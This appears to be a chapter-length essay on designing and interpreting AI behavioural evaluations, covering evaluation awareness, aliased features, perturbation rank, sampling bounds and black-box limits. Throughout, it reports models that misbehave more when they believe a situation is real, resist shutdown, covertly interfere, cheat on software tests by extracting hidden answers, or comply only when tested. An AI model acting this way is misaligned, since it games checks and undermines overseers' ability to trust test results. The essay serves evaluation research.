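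A model's behaviour may also depend on its recognizing that it is probably in a test. If all the scenarios in a suite are similarly artificial, this *evaluation awareness* may hardly vary between them. No environment then changes this cause of Y, so sets of features that omit it can pass the invariance test. The model could still behave differently in real use, where it has no reason to suspect a test.

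Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether its situation was real before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. This suggests the belief matters, but the experimenters did not set it. Whatever led Claude to call the situation real in some runs may also have led it to misbehave. If Claude had in effect chosen its action before it wrote the statement, the statement would be a descendant of the behaviour Y, and splitting the runs by a descendant of Y can produce a difference even if the belief has no causal effect.

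In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and models from other companies in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the other 8. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −36 to +53 percentage points, so we can't tell from these runs whether suspicion made secret interference more or less likely.

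A model that suspects a test need not become more obedient. In the shutdown experiment, DeepMind checked how often Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction to comply and in 89% of those with one. Given the compliance rates in the table, the instruction reduced non-compliant runs without this suspicion from about 62% of all runs to 2%, but non-compliant runs with the suspicion only from about 31% to 14%. Most of the remaining resistance thus came from runs in which Gemini had considered that it might be solving a puzzle. Without the corresponding figures for compliant runs, we can't tell whether the suspicion caused the resistance. A model that suspects a test may well behave differently depending on whether it expects a test of obedience or a puzzle.

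Järviniemi and colleagues also measured what makes models suspect a test, using three Claude 4.5 models that often voiced this suspicion in their reasoning. A goal conflict increased the odds that a model would do so by at most a factor of two. A goal conflict also increases misbehaviour, so its measured effect on behaviour may combine a direct effect with an indirect one through suspicion. If suspicion restrains these models, the effect on a model that suspected nothing would be larger than the one measured.

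Analysing only runs in which the model states no suspicion would not solve this, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from such runs, and they acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

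## How many variations show which inputs a model uses

In the earlier example, a model misbehaved in 80% of runs when it faced both a threat and a conflicting goal, and never when it faced neither. If only one of these two features matters, a third scenario with the threat alone is enough to show which one.

If both features may matter, three scenarios are enough only with an assumption about how their effects combine. Suppose the model misbehaves in 40% of runs with the threat alone and 80% with both the threat and the conflict. If the effects add, the conflict accounts for the other 40 points and would produce 40% by itself. But the conflict might increase misbehavior only when the threat is present, or it might produce 80% without any threat. These possibilities differ only in the fourth scenario, the conflict without the threat. Statisticians say that two features *interact* when the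 effect of one depends on the other.

### Counting scenarios

Suppose that each of m features is either present or absent, and that their effects add, as Järviniemi and colleagues assumed for the log-odds of misbehaviour. The equation for behaviour then has m + 1 unknowns, a baseline and one effect per feature, so evaluators need at least m + 1 scenarios, such as one with no features and one with each feature alone. The scenarios must also allow evaluators to separate the effects. If an angry customer appears in exactly those scenarios that have a deadline, evaluators can learn only the sum of the two effects, even from a hundred scenarios.

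With arbitrary interactions, each of the 2^m combinations can have its own rate of misbehaviour, and evaluators may have to run them all. For five features the counts are:

| Assumption | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| At most one feature matters | 4 |
| Effects add | 6 |
| Effects add, but any two features may interact | 16 |
| Any features may interact | 32 |

Four scenarios can be enough in the first row because each feature can appear in a different subset of them. The scenarios in which the model's behaviour changes then show which feature matters.

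Six scenarios are enough to calculate each feature's effect if the effects add, but not to check that they do, because an equation with six unknowns can fit any six results exactly. Suppose a model leaks a document only if the request is urgent *and* seems to come from the chief executive. Evaluators who introduced these two features and three others one at a time would never see a leak, and would conclude that none of the five matters. A seventh scenario with all five features would produce the leak, though it wouldn't show which features caused it.

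### A droplet and a ruler

Evaluators can multiply some inputs by a chosen factor instead of switching them on or off. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) work out how many such changes are needed to show which inputs a model uses. In their example, a vision–language model, which takes pictures or video along with text, is shown a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed. The correct speed is the product of three inputs: the distance d the droplet moves in pixels per frame, the scale c in millimetres per pixel, which the model has to get from the ruler, and the frame rate f, which the prompt states.

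Khanbayov and colleagues assume that the model's answer has the form

reported speed = κ · d^θ₁ · c^θ₂ · f^θ₃.

They call such a model *log-linear*, because the logarithm of the answer is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the inputs. An exponent of 1 means that the model uses an input correctly, and an exponent of 0 means that it ignores the input. If evaluators multiply the inputs by known factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ and compare the new answer with the old one, the ratio r of the two satisfies

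log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

The constant κ cancels, so the true speed isn't needed. Each such change, or perturbation, gives one linear equation for the three exponents, and the logarithms of its factors form one row of a *design matrix*. The rank of this matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a linear combination of the others. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that the ratios determine all the exponents if and only if the rank equals the number of inputs. If the rank is lower, some changes to the exponents leave every ratio the same.

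They use three perturbations. The first relabels the ruler, for instance so that every mark stands for twice the length. The second enlarges the whole picture, which doubles the droplet's movement in pixels but halves the number of millimetres per pixel. The third leaves the video alone and states twice the frame rate. With log 2 taken out as a common factor, the rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the rank is three. Four kinds of model would change their answers by these factors:

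| Model | Ruler relabelled ×2 | Picture enlarged ×2 | Stated frame rate ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything correctly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores only the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores only the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling the ruler alone doesn't distinguish a model that ignores only the ruler from one that always gives the same speed. Relabelling it by a factor of 100 instead of 2 wouldn't help, because a model that ignores the ruler still gives the same answer. Enlarging the picture alone doesn't distinguish a model that always gives the same speed from one that measures correctly, since neither model's answer changes. Together, the two perturbations distinguish all the models in the table except the first and third, which differ only in their use of the frame rate.

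Three perturbations and the original video make four versions. This is the same m + 1 as for additive features, because taking logarithms turns the multiplicative problem into an additive one.

The paper's title is a little too strong. Relabelling the ruler is enough to find θ₂, so one perturbation can show whether a log-linear model uses the ruler. The title also depends on allowing the exponents to take any value. If every exponent were either 0 or 1, a single perturbation that multiplied the three inputs by 2, 3 and 5 would identify all three exponents, because each of the eight possible models would give a different ratio, from 1 to 30. But this would fail if a model used an input only partly, which could easily happen.

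### What a model can score without looking

Khanbayov and colleagues also ask each model how many millimetres one mark on the ruler stands for. A third of the questions use the original ruler, a third use one relabelled to half the scale, and a third use one relabelled to double the scale. An answer within 10% of the displayed scale counts as correct. The original marks are 1.59 mm apart, so the correct ranges for the three rulers are about 1.43 to 1.75 mm, 0.71 to 0.87 mm and 2.86 to 3.49 mm.

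These ranges don't overlap, so an answer can be correct for only one version of the ruler. A model that ignores the ruler has the same distribution of answers for all three versions, so its expected score can't exceed 1/3, even if it guesses at random. A model that always answered 1.59 mm would score exactly 1/3.

In general, a model that ignores the input can score at most the largest share of questions that one fixed answer gets right. If half the questions used the original ruler, that maximum would be 1/2. In a shutdown suite where 90% of the scenarios call for compliance, a model that always complied would score 90%. The calculation doesn't need the log-linear assumption, but it does assume that nothing else reveals which version is shown. If the relabelled rulers looked blurred, for example, a model could exceed 1/3 without reading them.

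Scoring just above 1/3 wouldn't prove much either. With the 243 questions that Khanbayov and colleagues asked, a model would have to read the ruler correctly at least 41% of the time to have an 80% chance of significantly exceeding the limit. The real requirement is probably higher because the questions reuse the same 27 clips. They estimate it at between 47% and 51% for plausible amounts of similarity between answers to the same clip.

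### Results for three models

All three models did very badly. The first row of the table gives their correct readings of the ruler, and the other rows give the average factor by which their reported speeds changed.

| | Correct change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ruler readings | – | 0 of 243 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 243 |
| Ruler scale halved | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
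| Ruler scale doubled | 2 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Picture halved | 1 | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| Picture doubled | 1 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Stated frame rate halved | 0.5 | 0.68 | not run | not run |
| Stated frame rate doubled | 2 | 4.57 | not run | not run |

The readings were wrong because the models nearly always gave a round number. Qwen3-VL answered 1.0 mm every time, Gemini did so in 236 of 240 cases, and Qwen2.5-VL mostly answered 0.5 mm. Neither value is in any of the three correct ranges. If the ruler had been a millimetre ruler, as Khanbayov and colleagues first thought, always answering 1.0 mm would have scored about 1/3.

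The answers hardly changed when the ruler did, and this is therefore better evidence that the models ignored the ruler than a score of zero, which shows no more than a score of 1/3 would have. Khanbayov and colleagues illustrated this by telling the models to give a fixed speed and the original ruler's scale, whatever the video contained. All three complied in all 81 cases and scored exactly 1/3, more than any of them had scored when trying to read the ruler.

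To test whether the models failed only because they couldn't read the ruler, Khanbayov and colleagues stated the scale in text instead. Still, none of the models produced the correct pattern of ratios. Qwen3-VL came closest. Its median ratio was exactly 2 when the stated scale doubled, but its answers also changed when the picture was merely enlarged. So at least part of the failure seems to come from either converting pixels to millimetres or handling this unusual mixture of text and video.

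### When the responses are not log-linear

If a model is log-linear, halving and doubling the ruler's scale must give the same exponent. Qwen2.5-VL's average answer fell in both cases, giving exponents of +0.33 and −0.31. The other two models' average answers rose in both cases, though Gemini's individual ratios varied too much for a firm conclusion. None of the three models fits the assumption behind the rank theorem, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the theorem.

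Khanbayov and colleagues prove that the ratio is independent of the starting values, for every possible perturbation, only if the model is log-linear. Suppose a model averages the speed it measures with a fixed guess of 1 m/s. When the scale doubles, its answer for a droplet falling at 1 m/s rises from 1 to 1.5 m/s, which gives an exponent of 0.58. For a droplet falling at 3 m/s, the answer rises from 2 to 3.5 m/s, and the exponent is 0.81. The average exponent over many clips would therefore depend on how fast the droplets in them fell.

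Part of the theorem still holds for such models. Identifying which inputs a model uses takes at least as many independent perturbations as there are inputs, because if the ratios can't distinguish two log-linear models, they can't identify the right one in a larger collection that includes both. But that many perturbations may no longer be enough.

A stronger version of the same perturbation can also help, because a 10% change and a 700-fold change can reveal different things about the same input. A model might treat a small change in the ruler as a misprint but respond to a large one, or do the opposite. In an earlier benchmark by Puyin and colleagues, which stated a physical quantity in the prompt and multiplied it by factors of up to 700, some models treated implausible numbers as unreliable.

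Evaluators can check for this by repeating a perturbation at several sizes and from several starting points. If the effect varies, they have to map it. If it also depends on the other inputs, the number of versions grows as quickly as in the last row of the table for five features. The droplet experiment, with 27 clips from a single setup, is far too small for that.

### What training leaves undecided

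Aliased features cause problems in training data as well as in tests. If all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier can separate the two perfectly by language without learning anything about code. Experiments in 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, measured which feature a model learns in such cases.

The researchers trained the model to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, then tested it on the two missing combinations. A classifier that uses language would answer X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, while one that uses the presence of code would do the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered according to language.

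Testing one of the missing combinations would be enough to tell two such simple rules apart, but a model may also prefer one of the letters regardless of the input. Suppose the log-odds of answering X are b + L − C for Spanish prose and b − L + C for English code, where L and C are the influence of language and code and b is the preference for X. Subtracting the second from the first cancels b, and half the result is L − C, the amount by which the influence of language exceeds that of code. The researchers use this margin to decide which feature has more influence.

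The researchers compared 37 features in this way, including a confident tone, medical topics, lying and flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs. These features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could produce texts with all four combinations for 663 of them. They trained on each of those 663 pairs twice, once for each way of aliasing the two features, for a total of 1,326 contests.

A single number per feature, its *strength*, predicted most of the results, much as chess ratings predict games. When the researchers left out one pair and calculated the strengths from the others, they predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations. The language of the text was one of the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest,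 although harmful advice did better in a larger model. If all the examples used to train a lie detector came from one unusual source, the detector would therefore probably learn to recognize the source.

Telling the model which feature to use often helped with fine-tuning but had little effect on probes. A feature's strength can also change with the training data. In one case, the model learned mood when the training texts were either confident and happy or hesitant and sad, but learned confidence when they were either confident and sad or hesitant and happy. The missing combinations therefore still need to be tested, even when the strengths are known. The researchers, who left much of the work to AI tools, were about 80% confident in the overall picture but thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

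### Removing a suspected shortcut

In most real training data, two features are correlated but not completely aliased, and the data then don't determine how much a model relies on each. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests a model's reliance on a suspected feature by editing that feature out of a text. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" raises the odds of the contradiction label by a factor of 2.86, but a pair containing the word need not be a contradiction.

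Their method, UNMASK, first has a language model propose such patterns and write a short piece of code to detect each one. Statistical tests, repeated on a separate part of the data, then select the patterns that are correlated with a label. A second language model rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a third checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than a small threshold, and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

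They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, both trained on MNLI. Of ten patterns correlated with a label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio was 10. Two models can thus learn different shortcuts from the same training data, and a strong correlation in the data doesn't mean that a model relies on it.

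Ravuru and Srivastava found that when BERT judged whether film reviews were favourable, it used none of the 13 patterns they could test. Its answers hardly changed when the reviews were edited, but it may still use words such as "wonderful", because the edits had to keep a favourable review favourable and so left other signs of approval in place. The result is a useful check that the method doesn't mistake the real causes of a label for shortcuts, though they ran it only once and with one model.

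The edits can reintroduce aliasing. When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured effect may come from only one of them. In online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, all ten patterns seemed to influence BERT when removed jointly, but one failed a stricter test that removed a single pattern and kept the others. Rewriting a sentence can also change its style or length. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label, so the classifier would have been right to change its answer. The method also finds only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, which excludes many differences of topic and style.

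### Test sets that keep the shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shortcuts such as overlap in wording. After ordinary training, BERT answered only about 52% of these correctly. The best method for reducing its reliance on the patterns UNMASK had found raised this to 65%, while lowering accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most 1.2 percentage points. Even a very large set of new sentence pairs would not have revealed the problem if overlap was still a good clue in them.

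In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, while one that uses only colour is right 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training environment. A test in a new environment where colour matches the label 85% of the time would wrongly favour the colour classifier. The colour classifier does worse than the shape classifier only if colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

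*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for several standard training methods. The methods did well in the 80% and 90% environments but failed where colour pointed to the wrong label in 90% of pictures. Adding a 70% environment didn't close the gap, but adding one where colour was wrong in 80% of pictures closed most of it, because that environment resembled the one where the methods had failed.

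In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen generalizes the condition to require that the spurious correlation either reverse in the test environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. Many popular benchmarks don't seem to meet this condition. On these, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some researchers have concluded from this pattern that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

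In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks produce this pattern because their test data preserve the correlations. With the two digit classifiers, if colour matches the label 85% of the time in the test environment, the colour classifier beats the shape classifier in both training and testing, and accuracy seems to carry over. If colour matches only 10% of the time, the colour classifier still does better in training but does far worse in testing. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmark datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. This may also help explain why ordinary training did so well on DomainBed, one of the benchmark collections in the audit.

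Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. If a second hospital also took most of its X-rays after treatment, the model would pass a test there and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. To expose the problem, a test would need to include untreated patients with collapsed lungs, or patients who had a chest tube for some other reason.

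Accuracy on the line can still be good news for someone who will use a model under the benchmark's conditions, but it isn't evidence about conditions in which the correlation breaks. To find such conditions, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which may unintentionally change many correlations.

An average can hide a model's results on the right cases even when the test set includes them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of their test set, yet the overall results still showed accuracy on the line. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test on online comments, BERT was right 92.6% of the time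 overall. They divided the comments into sixteen groups, according to whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned, such as a religion or gender. BERT's accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%.

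## What a passed suite certifies about situations it did not include

The email assistant in the earlier example could pass a suite that introduced features one at a time and still leak a confidential document later, because the leak occurred only when urgency and the chief executive's name appeared together. What a passed suite shows about untested situations depends on what evaluators want to claim and how they chose the scenarios.

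### Can, depends on, never

One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* do something. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Such a run shows that the model can exploit a test, but not that it can do the task. A failure shows less than a success, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time.

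To show that a model's behaviour *depends* on an input, evaluators need scenarios that differ in that input and are otherwise alike, or otherwise differ only at random. The behaviour must also vary, because otherwise invariant causal prediction (ICP) returns no causes. If a model never leaks anything, the results therefore don't show which features of the requests the model's behaviour depends on.

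The claim that a model will *never* do something covers every situation it could meet, and no suite can include them all. Khanbayov and colleagues cite two arguments against making such claims from behaviour alone. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to find a capability is not evidence that it's absent. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that conceals a property produces the same record as a model without it. The first argument is too strong if the search would probably have found the behaviour had it been common, because failing to find it is then evidence that it's rare or absent. If the situations were sampled at random, we can calculate how common the behaviour could still be.

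### Drawing scenarios at random

Let p be the share of failures in a stated population of scenarios, such as all the requests that a company's staff sent to an assistant last year. If evaluators draw k of them at random, the model passes all k with probability (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Random scenarios, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
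|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large k the bound is roughly 3/k. A model with a true failure rate above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 random scenarios. If a model fails one of the 59, the bound rises to 7.8%, and evaluators who planned to allow one failure would have needed 93 scenarios for a 5% bound. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests.

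Random sampling is good at finding the leak that the one-at-a-time suite missed, as long as urgency and the chief executive's name often appear together. If each appears in half of the scenarios, independently, both appear in a quarter of them and the model leaks. Ten random scenarios then have a 94% chance of including a leak. If each appears independently in only a tenth of real requests, the leak rate is 1%, and evaluators need to sample about 299 requests for a 95% chance of seeing a leak.

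These bounds don't apply to hand-picked scenarios. The formula multiplies by 1 − p once for each scenario because a random draw has probability p of landing on a failure. A scenario that a researcher invents has no such probability. It may be harder than anything in real use, or the whole suite may miss a kind of failure the researcher didn't think of, and the results don't show which. Dropping scenarios that "didn't work" makes this worse. Hand-picked scenarios are still often the best way to find a rare failure, but if the model passes them all, evaluators can't use that result to bound its failure rate.

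A compromise is to write templates and fill in their details at random. The bound then holds for the population the templates generate, but it doesn't establish whether that population resembles real use.

### Why reruns are not new scenarios

Language models are partly random, so evaluators usually run each scenario several times. If a model always fails in 5% of scenarios and never fails in the rest, and evaluators draw ten scenarios and run each a hundred times, the model has a 60% chance of passing all 1,000 runs. Treating those runs as independent draws would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 5%.

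Real results cluster similarly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If the agent succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, two-thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks. Six runs of one task then provide about as much information about its average success rate as 1.4 runs of separate tasks, and a million runs would provide only as much as 1.5.

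Running many scenarios once each is therefore a better use of a fixed budget. Evaluators who do repeat runs can count a scenario as failed if any of its runs fails. If 59 randomly drawn scenarios each pass all ten runs, then, with 95% confidence, a new scenario drawn at random from the same population has at most a 5% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

Scenarios from one template can cluster too. Järviniemi and colleagues randomly varied many features within their 11 scenarios, but they still had only 11 draws for a claim about new *kinds* of scenario. Even if those 11 had been a random sample and a model had passed every run, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 24%.

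### A time horizon based on five tasks

The best-known case of a suite with too few informative tasks is METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length, measured in human working time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

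Five tasks can determine little about a model's horizon. If a model completed three of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run roughly from 15% to 95%, so we couldn't tell whether the tasks were above or below its horizon. If it completed all five, we could conclude that its success rate at that length was at least about 55%, but we couldn't tell where it begins to fail. Results on shorter tasks help only if we assume a shape for the curve relating success rate to task length. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had trouble putting an upper limit on the model's ability because it had solved some of the hardest tasks.

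For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended even more on what counted as a pass. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

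METR has since extended its suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The figures for Mythos Preview above come from the older suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models have to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

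Longer tasks can narrow the interval, but the population of tasks still matters. METR's older tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and METR says that agents do worse on messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published data in the same detail.

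### Extending a claim through causes

A sampling bound applies only to the population sampled, but a causal claim can extend to other populations. Suppose half of the scenarios in a suite involve a conflict between an assistant's goals and its employer's, and evaluators find that the assistant leaks documents in 20% of those scenarios and in none of the others. The overall failure rate is 10%. If only one real request in a thousand contains a conflict, the evaluators can predict a failure rate of 0.02% in real use without drawing a new sample.

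This prediction requires the model to stay the same, so a retrained version needs new tests. The listed features must also have the same effect in the new situations as in the old ones. A goal conflict that develops over weeks of correspondence may not affect the model the way one described in a single sentence does, and a feature the evaluators never listed, such as a second language, may also matter. The prediction covers changes in how often the listed features occur and how they combine, provided the suite tested those combinations or the evaluators have a good reason to assume how the effects add up.

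The 0.02% figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the model never leaks in scenarios without a conflict. If the evaluators ran 150 random scenarios of this kind and saw no leaks, the leak rate in them could still be as high as 2%, a hundred times the prediction.

### When invariance carries over to unseen environments

Causal identification has a similar problem, because a relation that has been stable in every environment so far may not be stable in the next. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, calculate how many environments one must see before expecting the relation to remain stable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They assume that relations are linear, that interventions leave the equation for Y unchanged, and that past and future environments are independent random draws from one distribution of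 interventions.

They call a prediction rule approximately invariant if its coefficients are nearly the best possible in every environment, meaning that the slope of the squared error with respect to those coefficients is at most a small number ε. They then treat each rule as a classifier that sorts interventions by whether the rule stays approximately invariant under them. Standard learning theory gives the number of examples after which a classifier that has made no mistakes will probably make few in future. In the table, δ′ is the permitted probability that the relation fails in a new environment. The last column sets δ′ to 5% and omits a constant factor that the theory doesn't specify.

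| Interventions | Order of environments needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with n predictors | n⁴/δ′ | 200,000 for n = 10 |
| Fixing the values of k particular variables | k⁴/δ′ | 1,620 for k = 3 |
| Changing the equations of k variables with at most d parents each | d^(4k)/δ′ | 81,920 for k = 3, d = 2 |

These numbers are large because they cover every possible rule, including one that an investigator chooses after seeing the data. By the formula for passed scenarios, a single rule fixed in advance needs only 59 random environments for the same 5%. For 1,024 rules fixed in advance, one for each subset of ten predictors, 194 environments are enough. An investigator can therefore use far fewer environments by choosing the rule on some and testing it on fresh ones.

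The result holds without assuming faithfulness. If effects cancel in all the environments observed, they will probably cancel in the next one too, since it comes from the same distribution. But the guarantee is weaker, because it allows rare exceptions. Parulekar and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of variables in which X₁ is always 1, each later variable either copies the one before it or, with probability ½, is set to 0, and the last one affects Y. With ten links, X₁ influences Y only if all ten are intact, which happens in one environment in 1,024. An investigator who saw 59 environments would have a 94% chance of missing this influence, and the number of environments needed to rule it out with certainty could grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

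In their simulations, far fewer environments were enough. They used a system of seven variables, disturbed three of them, and observed between 3 and 20 training environments. Most of the sets that were approximately invariant in training remained so in most new environments of the same kind. Fewer did when the new environments instead flipped the signs of randomly chosen coefficients.

If all ten links were usually intact in real use, the guarantee would not apply, because future environments would not come from the sampled distribution.

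### Conditions that tests rarely meet

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies this mismatch in black-box evaluations of AI models, where the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. He imagines a model that behaves safely except under a trigger condition, which occurs with probability ε in tests and a larger probability δ in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

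If none of m random tests contains the trigger, which has probability (1 − ε)^m, a safe model and an unsafe one produce identical records. Any estimate of the risk in use must then be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, for the worse of the two, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference in average harm between trigger conditions and ordinary ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one test in a thousand involves snow, half of the owner's trips do, and the car always fails in snow, 59 tests have a 94% chance of including no snow at all. The expected error is then at least 12 percentage points. The 5% bound from 59 passed tests would still be correct for the population tested, but not for this owner. About 3,000 tests would give a 95% chance of including snow at least once.

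Letting evaluators choose each test based on earlier results doesn't help against triggers scattered at random among all inputs. But on average these triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error is at most εL/4, which for ε = 0.001 is no more than 0.025 percentage points, a much less alarming result than the one about snow. To make the triggers common in use but almost impossible for evaluators to find, Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction in which whoever deploys the model holds a secret key for generating them.

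He acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that his bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. In practice, evaluators can sample from real use, where common situations are likely to appear. If half of an owner's trips are snowy, five trips drawn at random have a 97% chance of including snow. Evaluators can also release a model gradually and monitor it, but neither approach is enough when even the first failure would be unacceptable.

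### Models that respond to the test

Sampling more scenarios doesn't help if a model misbehaves only when it isn't being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a hypothesis about a model's alignment verifiable if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of test results. He allows models to respond to any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. If a model can be flexible enough in this way and evaluators see only its behaviour, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to the class of *conditionally compliant* models, which includes both models that behave well everywhere and models that behave well only when tested.

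In the terms used for small suites, being tested is aliased with every scenario. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the important question is how well real models fit them. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when explicit signals showed that it was being evaluated. Its behaviour diverged when the prompts only implied this. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a model, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it does so by accident.

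He doesn't conclude that behavioural tests are useless. They can find violations and establish bounds on a model's behaviour within the conditions tested. They can also catch a model that recognizes tests imperfectly. If the model has a 5% chance of mistaking each test scenario for real use, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it does, 59 scenarios have a 95% chance of exposing it. Making the tests more realistic raises that 5% and so reduces the number of scenarios needed.

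Both Santos-Grueiro and Srivastava see evidence from inside the model as a way around this limit. Srivastava considers a probe that reads the model's internal activations to detect the trigger condition. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 13.5% of a sample from real use, an evaluator can correct for these error rates and estimate that the condition occurs in (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10% of cases, without seeing any misbehaviour.

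However, the method needs cases from real use, or something close to them, and it works badly for rare conditions. If the condition occurs in one case in a thousand, the probe flags 5.085% of cases, compared with 5% if the condition never occurs. It takes about 67,000 cases to make the standard error as small as that difference. Evaluators also need the probe's error rates, which they can measure only on examples where they already know whether the condition is present. Like the lie detector mentioned earlier, the probe may detect only where those examples came from.

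A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and The Decoder reports that METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious. METR also warned that fewer signs of bad behaviour in future models could mean that they had learned to evade detection. Internal evidence can rule out some models that fit the test results, but evaluators also have to test the tools they use to gather it.

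### A worked certificate

Claims about a tested model are easier to judge when evaluators also state what they are not claiming, as METR does in its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5. Using five tasks and 10 business days of access, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR says it is not judging the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

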